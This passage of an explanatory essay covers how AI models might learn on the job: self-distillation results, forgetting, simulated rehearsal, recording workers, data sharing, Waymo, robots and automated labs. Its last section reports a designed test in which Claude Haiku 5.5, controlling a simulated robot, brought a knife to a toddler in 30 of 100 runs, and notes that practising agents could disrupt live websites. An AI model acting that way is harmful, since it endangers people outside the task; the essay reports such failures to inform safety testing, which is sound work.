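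Several groups published versions of this method in early 2026, differing mainly in what the teacher sees. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) describes the version by Siyan Zhao and colleagues, in which the teacher sees a reference solution. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues give the teacher an expert's demonstration or a passage of text. Ye and colleagues give it lessons from the model's own earlier attempts, which is closest to learning on the job.

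#### Results on new skills and facts

In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, a model attempted 30 problems and wrote down lessons without seeing the right answers. The team then trained these lessons into a model of the same size. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, or of games won, on new problems. Its last column shows how well the model trained on the game still followed ordinary instructions.

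| | Mathematics | Frozen Lake, a grid game | Old skill after training on the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.0 | 6.3 | 67.3 |
| Lessons in context | 77.6 | 20.2 | not tested |
| Lessons trained in, using the teacher's answers | 78.5 | 22.9 | 65.1 |
| Lessons trained in, using the student's answers | 79.7 | 26.5 | 67.1 |

Training the lessons into the student model worked better than leaving them in context, perhaps because the student also trained on additional practice tasks. The lessons came from 30 problems, but the training used 6,400 answers to further tasks (50 batches of 128), so the method still needs a supply of tasks that resemble the job. An accounting firm's model would have only that week's invoices, unless it could invent realistic ones. The gains may also be somewhat overstated, because the team saved a version of the model every two steps and chose the one that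 did best on the test itself.

A model that learns for years also needs its teacher to be updated, and updating the teacher can make training unstable. On the puzzle game Sokoban, the student reached 53.9 percent with a fixed teacher but only 18.8 percent with a teacher that shared its changing weights. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) lists two compromises. Developers can replace the teacher from time to time, or give it a running average of the student's recent weights, as Shenfeld and colleagues do.

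Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn new facts from about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025. After ordinary next-token training on the articles, it answered 9 percent of questions with every detail correct. Training on questions and answers raised this to 80 percent, and self-distillation raised it to 89 percent, compared with 91 percent for a model given the right article with each question. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid, the three trained models scored 7, 80 and 98 percent respectively.

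These results support Patel's view that a model shouldn't learn from a session by memorising the transcript. They also suggest that one firm may have enough text to learn from, since it might easily have 200,000 tokens of manuals and messages. But the team first had to generate questions and answers about five times as long as the articles. In a job, a person or a model would have to decide which questions were worth asking.

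Self-distillation may work better with frontier models than with the small ones in these experiments, because it relies on the teacher's ability to learn in context. On science questions, it did worse than ordinary imitation with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better with 7 billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion.

#### Forgetting old skills

The same weights hold many skills, so training a model on one can damage others. When a model loses skills suddenly and severely, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting, which they first observed over 35 years ago.

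Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model three skills in turn: answering science questions, using software tools and medical reasoning. With ordinary imitation, the model got worse at each skill as soon as training moved to the next, but with self-distillation it kept earlier skills while learning new ones. It still lost some older abilities, and self-distillation used about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary imitation and took four times as long.

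Small losses would matter more in a job where the model is updated often. If each daily update removed 0.2 percent of what remained of an old skill and nothing restored it, about 39 percent of the skill would be gone after 250 working days (1 − 0.998²⁵⁰). Training a model on three skills in succession is not enough to show whether this would happen.

*Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) describes a longer test, in which a model that manages computing resources learns in eight successive stages. In one version, familiar requests return under different conditions, much as in ordinary work, where the instruction to schedule the repairs stays the same but the right schedule changes. Because the requests are familiar, the software can't rely on recognising each new kind of instruction and switching to a separate set of weights for it.

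Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data, a method called replay. But the developer has to keep the old examples, which a law firm or hospital might not allow.

Another option is to leave the main weights alone and train a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each employer. Google already lets customers do this with Gemini, according to Transformer. Adapters save storage, because a separate copy of Llama 3 70B for each of a million users would take up 140 petabytes. But they are better suited to small adjustments than to large new skills. Pooled updates such as Cursor's avoid separate copies by giving every customer the same model, but the accounting firm's rule about train tickets would be wrong for most other firms.

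### Rehearsal in a self-built simulation

The accounting model might not need more invoices from the firm if it could invent realistic ones. It would build a simulation of what it had seen at work, practise in it, and update its weights. Patel calls this "dreaming" in the June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast and considers it much more speculative than self-distillation.

The main precedent is EfficientZero, an agent that learns to predict how a game will respond and uses those predictions to test possible moves. Its successor, EfficientZero V2, took 100,000 actions in each of several Atari games, or about two hours of play per game. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that its average score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human baseline is 1. EfficientZero V2 still did badly in some games where rewards are rare.

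EfficientZero learns faster than a beginner if only real play is counted. Patel notes that it also plays dozens of simulated games for each step in the real one, so it looks much less efficient if those count too. Real experience is the right measure for learning a job, because only real experience is scarce.

But success at Atari did not carry over to games with less familiar rules. Botos and colleagues tested EfficientZero V2, which was one of the two RL agents that needed orders of magnitude more steps than people. An agent has to understand a game's rules before it can simulate the game well, and an agent that starts with no knowledge of them may need a lot of real play to learn them.

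Later systems have learned to simulate richer worlds. Dreamer 4, which the LessWrong essay also describes, learned a simulation of the game *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then practised entirely inside that simulation and learned to obtain diamonds, a task that takes thousands of decisions. But the recordings amount to more than a year of full-time work for a single game with fixed rules. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) describes a system that starts with less data. It predicts what will happen next in an unfamiliar game, then updates all its weights after every observation, replaying older observations to limit forgetting.

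An office is harder to simulate than a game. A colleague's reply may depend on a conversation the model has no record of, and errors accumulate over a long simulation. If each step has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, only about 37 percent of 100-step simulations will be free of errors (0.99¹⁰⁰). A model might then learn a plan that works only because of a mistake in its simulation.

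Rehearsal should still help with the parts of a job a model has seen often enough to reproduce, such as entering invoices in the firm's accounting software, but it can't supply facts the model has never observed, such as the coffee shop's sales at a price of 15 dollars.

### Greenblatt's comparison with a human lifetime

Replying to Patel's 2025 essay, Ryan Greenblatt asked what would follow if AI matched people at learning from little data. Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, about 3,300 times as many. If an algorithm learned as much from each example as the best people do, and used no more computation than a brain, one such run could complete 3,300 lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt argued that the result would be vastly superhuman almost at once.

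There is enough text for such a run. At 200 million tokens per lifetime, 3,300 lifetimes come to about 660 billion tokens, far less than developers already use. This text would not include how the factory schedules its repairs, but a model that learned so efficiently could find that out from one worker.

The argument depends on how much computation a model needs to learn from each example, as Greenblatt acknowledged. Self-distillation, replay and rehearsal all save data by using more computation, and *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* predicts that most other methods will too. If data-efficient learning took 3,300 times as much computation as the brain uses, a run of 10²⁷ operations would provide only one lifetime of learning.

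Greenblatt still expects AI to automate AI research first, because developers can compensate for inefficient learning. They can build many practice environments, use more computation where feedback is scarce, and train a model once and then run millions of copies of it.

### What developers have released

In January 2026, Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" that year. As of early December, no leading developer appears to have announced a general-purpose model whose weights keep changing as each person uses it. The leading developers' products instead rely on long contexts, stored notes, searches of outside records, and sometimes adapters.

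Titans, a design from Google, adds a small memory module to a language model and updates the module's weights when the input is unexpected, while the main model stays fixed. Nested Learning, also from Google, divides a model into parts that change at different speeds, so that some can take in new information quickly while others preserve what the model already knows. HOPE, a model built this way, did better than standard designs on several tests, but its largest version has only 1.3 billion parameters.

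Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Google's tests did not measure whether HOPE could learn new skills in real settings. Liu also pointed out that people still have to prepare the training data. A system that learned as people do would have to choose what to learn from an ordinary day's events. The self-distillation experiments have the same limitation, because researchers chose the problems, articles and demonstrations.

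Whether Douglas was right depends partly on what counts as continual learning. Frontier models can now learn a new game within one session from fewer actions than most people need, but it is much less clear that they can build up skill over months in one job. A direct test would start a model and a new employee in the same job on the same day and compare them after six months.

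## How fast data can be gathered from workplaces, laboratories and machines

A six-month test can run only twice a year, however many models take part. In each round of online learning, a model acts, users react, and the developer trains the model on their reactions. A developer with a five-hour training cycle like Cursor's can complete about 1,750 rounds a year. If each result takes three months to arrive, the developer can complete only four. A thousand copies of the model would produce 4,000 results a year instead of four, but the developer would still have only four chances to act on what it learned.

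Running more trials in parallel can reduce the number of rounds needed. Suppose a coffee chain has 30 yes-or-no questions about how to run its shops. Each trial takes three months, and the right answer to each question shows up only in shops that already have all the earlier answers right. With two trial shops, the chain settles one question per round and needs seven and a half years. With 1,024 shops, it can test every combination of answers to ten questions at once (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so it needs three rounds, or nine months. With about a million shops, it can test 20 questions at once, but that saves only one more round, or three months.

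The chain can also start new trials every day instead of waiting for old ones to finish. Results then arrive daily, but each one is still for a decision made three months earlier. An early sign of the final result would shorten the rounds. If customers who return within a week usually become regulars, the chain can judge a change after a week, though it will sometimes be wrong.

### Recording people at work

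To learn work that people already do, AI needs data from many people more than it needs repeated rounds of data collection. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have about 300 years of experience of each job within four months. Four months is about 667 working hours, so each group would record about 667,000 hours. Patel estimates that a new employee usually knows a job after 1,000 hours, so the recordings would be enough for a model that needed up to about 670 times as much experience as a person.

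The cost depends on how much extra work the recording involves. Former investment bankers who built financial models for OpenAI reportedly earned about $150 an hour, according to Forethought. At that rate, 667,000 hours would cost $100 million, and gathering that many hours for each of a thousand occupations would cost $100 billion. People who only had to wear a camera while doing their usual work would probably accept much less. At $15 an hour, the total would be $10 billion, not much more than the billions that AI companies already spend on outside data each year.

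Most of today's spending is on data that is more structured than recordings of ordinary work. Mercor, a marketplace for experts who produce training data, reportedly had gross revenue of about $2 billion a year by mid-2026, and its competitor Surge AI about $1 billion. Forethought cautions that such figures overstate how much expert work goes into the leading models, because they include the platforms' margins, work by non-experts and sales to other customers. Transformer reports that recordings of experts at their jobs would probably be too unstructured for current training methods. Forethought's estimate assumes that AI systems have already invented better methods.

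Four months of recordings would leave gaps even for a very good learner. A video may show a mechanic stopping a machine but not the vibration the mechanic felt through the floor. Having the mechanic explain aloud may not fill the gap, because people often can't say how they know something. Forethought expects AI to learn skills specific to one role more slowly, by shadowing the one person who has them, as an apprentice would.

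The recordings would also contain few or no examples of rare events. The 1,000 recordings cover 333 working years, so a problem that each worker meets once in 50 working years would appear about seven times. A serious accident that happens once in 1,000 working years would have about a 28 percent chance of appearing at least once (1 − e^(−0.333)).

The recordings also can't show results that take longer than four months, although old records sometimes can. A bank already knows which of its loans from five years ago went bad, so a model could learn from those cases immediately. But the files cover only the loans that the bank approved and leave out most of the reasoning behind each decision.

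Reed objects in *The Goodhart Singularity* that for most tasks the relevant data does not exist yet. People have written a great deal about how to raise money for a company, but hardly anyone has published a step-by-step record of doing it. Recordings would answer this part of the objection by creating that record. They would not answer Reed's further point that some information exists only once people respond to a new offer. For example, recordings of human negotiators show how suppliers treat people, but suppliers might treat an AI negotiator quite differently.

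### Whether firms will share

Forethought is more confident that the data could be collected than that organisations will agree to share it. A company's private knowledge may be its main advantage over its competitors, who could buy access to any general model that an AI company trained on it. AI companies currently attract business customers by promising never to train on their data.

Forethought first replies that an AI company could offer a firm more than its expected future profits, perhaps in the AI company's shares, because a model that combined the knowledge of many firms could create far more value than any one of them earns. Some chief executives might still refuse because they want to keep running their business or hope for a better offer.

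A footnote in Forethought's essay shows how holding out could prevent a deal. Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company owns the scarce resource and takes $4. The two sellers share the remaining $1, which is less than the $2 they made together before, so no two companies will sell without the third. A sale by all three is also unstable, because at least one company would get $3 or less when it could get $4 by holding out.

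Forethought does not know how realistic this example is. An all-or-nothing contract would solve the problem, since a company that refused to sign would cancel the whole sale and stay at $1. But with thousands of firms, one stubborn owner could block the contract.

Forethought's second reply, which it finds more convincing, is that an AI company could train a separate model for each firm and promise not to use it anywhere else. The firm would keep its advantage, but the model would learn from much less data. If the 1,000 workers belonged to 50 firms with 20 workers each, each firm's model would have about 13,300 hours of recordings instead of 667,000. Each model would therefore have to learn far more efficiently, needing at most 13 times as much experience as a person, whereas a model trained on all the recordings could need up to 670 times as much.

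Privacy law also affects exclusive and pooled models differently. Narayanan and Kapoor count it among the limits on how much data organisations can pool. Forethought thinks it is a weak barrier, because companies already let cloud providers handle sensitive data, a firm can keep the training inside its own systems, and AI will get better at removing protected details. It still expects real delays in heavily regulated industries. The cloud comparison fits exclusive models well but pooled models less well, because a cloud provider stores a hospital's records for that hospital and does not use them to improve a product for others.

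Reed expects the owners of data to have more power than they now realise, and suggests that AI companies may enter industries to get the data they need. A developer that ran its own accounting firm could record its staff without negotiating with a rival, but it would have data on only its own clients and would still have to wait for the tax authority.

Forethought guesses that AI will learn most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. If recording took four months, that would leave eight months for contracts, training and corrections, or enough for two rounds of three-month trials. This schedule seems possible for office work whose results are known quickly, if the new learning algorithms are as good as Forethought expects. It seems too fast for construction or lending. Public hospitals and courts also face less competitive pressure to hand over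 their data.

### Self-driving cars

Gathering data can be slow when mistakes could injure people, as with self-driving cars. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe how safety concerns slowed a feedback loop in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions, those conditions produced better data, and the data led to better cars.

Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo (2023) reported its first million miles with no human driver about 14 years later, in February 2023. The next 270 million miles took less than three and a half years. The total reached 127 million miles through September 2025 (CleanTechnica, 2025) and 271.3 million by June 2026, according to Waymo. The cars now cover more than 4 million miles a week.

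Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities. It reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury and 95 percent fewer with serious or fatal injuries. The latter is a reduction of 55 crashes, which implies about 3 instead of 58. The comparison is limited because the human figures leave out freeways. Analysts also caution that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

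Results like these need a lot of driving because serious crashes are rare. Waymo estimates that human drivers have about 0.21 per million miles. If a new car's true rate were r per million miles, its chance of driving n million miles without a serious crash would be about e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. The car must therefore drive 3/0.21, or about 14 million miles, without a serious crash to show with 95 percent confidence that it has fewer of them than people do. Waymo could not have shown this in early 2023, but its fleet now drives that far in less than four weeks. For a kind of accident that human drivers have once in 100 million miles, the same standard requires 300 million miles without one, more than Waymo had driven in total by June 2026.

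The maker of a self-driving car that learned more efficiently would still need just as many miles to prove that it was safe. Transformer puts the practice a teenager needs before driving at roughly 20 hours, and a car that learned as quickly would need far less data to become a good driver. But people give teenagers the benefit of the doubt because they have seen millions of others learn to drive, and the first cars with a new kind of software have no such history.

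Waymo's expansion suggests that the first deployment in an industry may be slow and later ones much faster, though companies differ from each other more than city streets do. Waymo didn't have to repeat 14 years of development in each city, so much of what its software learned in Phoenix and San Francisco must have carried over. In Atlanta, it has driven only 8.6 million miles and already reports 87 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have there.

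Waymo announced in July 2019 that its software had driven 10 billion miles in simulation. Its cars had by then driven somewhat more than 10 million miles on public roads, so more than 99 percent of the total distance was simulated. A simulator can repeat a dangerous junction thousands of times with small changes, but engineers first have to learn from real driving which situations are dangerous and how other drivers behave in them. Waymo's two decades of mostly simulated practice gives little support to the idea that simulation removes the need for time in the real world. Gathering data was not the only reason the work took that long, however, since the cars also had to wait for better sensors and AI methods.

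### Robots

A robot that drops a cardboard box does little harm, so a company can let it practise more freely than a self-driving car. But nobody has a collection of recorded movements comparable in size to the internet. One of the largest known collections belongs to Generalist AI, which reported in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of recordings of people and machines handling objects and was adding about 10,000 hours a week. That total is less than half of the 667,000 hours of recordings that Forethought's plan would require for a single job.

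Robots can add to this data through their own practice. In late 2025, Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, trained a version of its π0.6 model on demonstrations, on corrections from people who took over when the robot made mistakes, and on the robot's own successes and failures. It reported that this more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry. The corrections serve the same purpose as in DAgger. But each robot practises in real time, and a person has to restock supplies such as coffee.

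#### How much robot data general models need

Developers may now need less robot data than before. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) describes how general models not built for robots have begun to control them well. Over the past year, GPT-6 Astra beat leading specialised models at handling objects. In November 2026, general language models held the first two places on the index in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every system designed for robots. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in one year, then to 43 percent in the next three months. However, robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

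Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested how well general models could control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks after very little practice. Each model had five practice attempts at each task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. The testers then put the model in ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, including every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart.

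The models failed mostly at tasks that depend on careful handling. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts they put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack. General knowledge seems to replace robot data when the main difficulty is working out what to do, but not yet when it is handling a soft or slippery object.

新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports a similar division in an October test. Four general models beat specialised ones at following instructions and understanding space, but all four were worse than a specialised model at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. In one task, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it so awkwardly that it failed. When the testers added an instruction to take the pot by its handles, the robot lifted it properly with both hands. That one instruction may have replaced many demonstrations, although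 somebody had to notice that it was missing.

#### The packing trial at Mercedes-Benz

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. In trials at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets from bins and sorted them into containers for the production line. They succeeded 96 percent of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), which describes the project as a proof of concept. A related model helps speed up development by generating simulated training data from real situations and analysing the robots' failures.

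The head of Apptronik, which makes the robots, credits a few weeks of additional training with large gains and says that little of the improvement was lost on the real production line, according to *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026). The article also reports that Google did not disclose the number of trials, which affects how precisely the success rate can be estimated. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, their true success rate could plausibly be from about 80 to nearly 100 percent. With 960 successes in 1,000 trials, the range would be about 95 to 97 percent.

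A factory would probably want far fewer failures than one in 25. By the same reasoning as for the cars, a robot must make about 3,000 picks without a failure to show that it fails less than once in a thousand. If each pick takes 30 seconds, one robot can do this in 25 hours. A company can therefore go through many rounds of training and testing in a year with robots that sort brackets. Robots that care for elderly people will take much longer to train and test, because serious accidents are rare and nobody will accept them as a normal part of training.

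### Laboratories

In an automated laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic materials this way. Its robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reports that the A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, or more than two a day.

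Most of these successes didn't require learning from new experiments. Software trained on published recipes found working recipes for 35 of the 41, and the laboratory found the other six by changing recipes that had failed.

Leeman and other chemists then disputed the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024). They argued that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials, and that about two-thirds of its reported successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than predicted. The robots had run the experiments, but the software that analyzed the X-ray patterns had apparently misinterpreted many of them. Running experiments faster doesn't help much unless the laboratory can also identify the products correctly.

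Automation also can't shorten the process under study. A furnace needs hours to heat and cool a sample, which still allows hundreds of rounds a year. Transformer describes a much slower case, a trial of medicines against ageing that might take 60 years to show which ones work. A thousand robots could test a thousand medicines in parallel, but researchers would still wait 60 years for the first complete answer unless they found a reliable early sign of slower ageing.

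AI may come to produce ideas faster than laboratories can test them, but that would not mean science had slowed down. Suppose a laboratory used to have ten ideas a month and test all ten. If AI raises this to 20 ideas and 12 tests, a backlog grows by eight ideas a month even though the laboratory tests more than before. The laboratory may also gain by choosing the best 12 ideas to test. If AI systems become much better at generating ideas, the gap between ideas and tests will widen unless they also find cheaper and faster ways to test those ideas.

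### Practice that affects other people

A model can practise on live websites from the data centre, but other people own those sites and have to deal with what the model does there. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that booking travel or serving customers is far less dangerous than driving, but that the consequences of mistakes are still serious enough to make it hard for agents to learn from real experience.

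An agent that practised on a live airline website might hold seats that passengers wanted, or send the airline's staff complaints about flights that nobody had taken. On a replica site, the developer could delete the bookings and complaints.

RL makes this problem larger because it requires so many attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 had an unwanted effect on someone outside the company, 2,000 test runs would cause about two such incidents, but 10 million practice runs would cause about 10,000. A developer can reduce the rate with better safeguards or have a person approve each risky action, which is slow. Replica websites avoid both the incidents and the delay, but they may not match the originals closely.

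The same difficulty is more dangerous with robots. Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave five Claude models six everyday situations, first as written questions and then as tasks for a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved well in writing but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. The team designed the situations to expose failures, so robots in real homes would not fail this often. But developers can't rely on written tests to decide when a robot is ready to practise near people. They have to start with simulations, then move to closely supervised trials in real homes, where practice can't run faster than real time.
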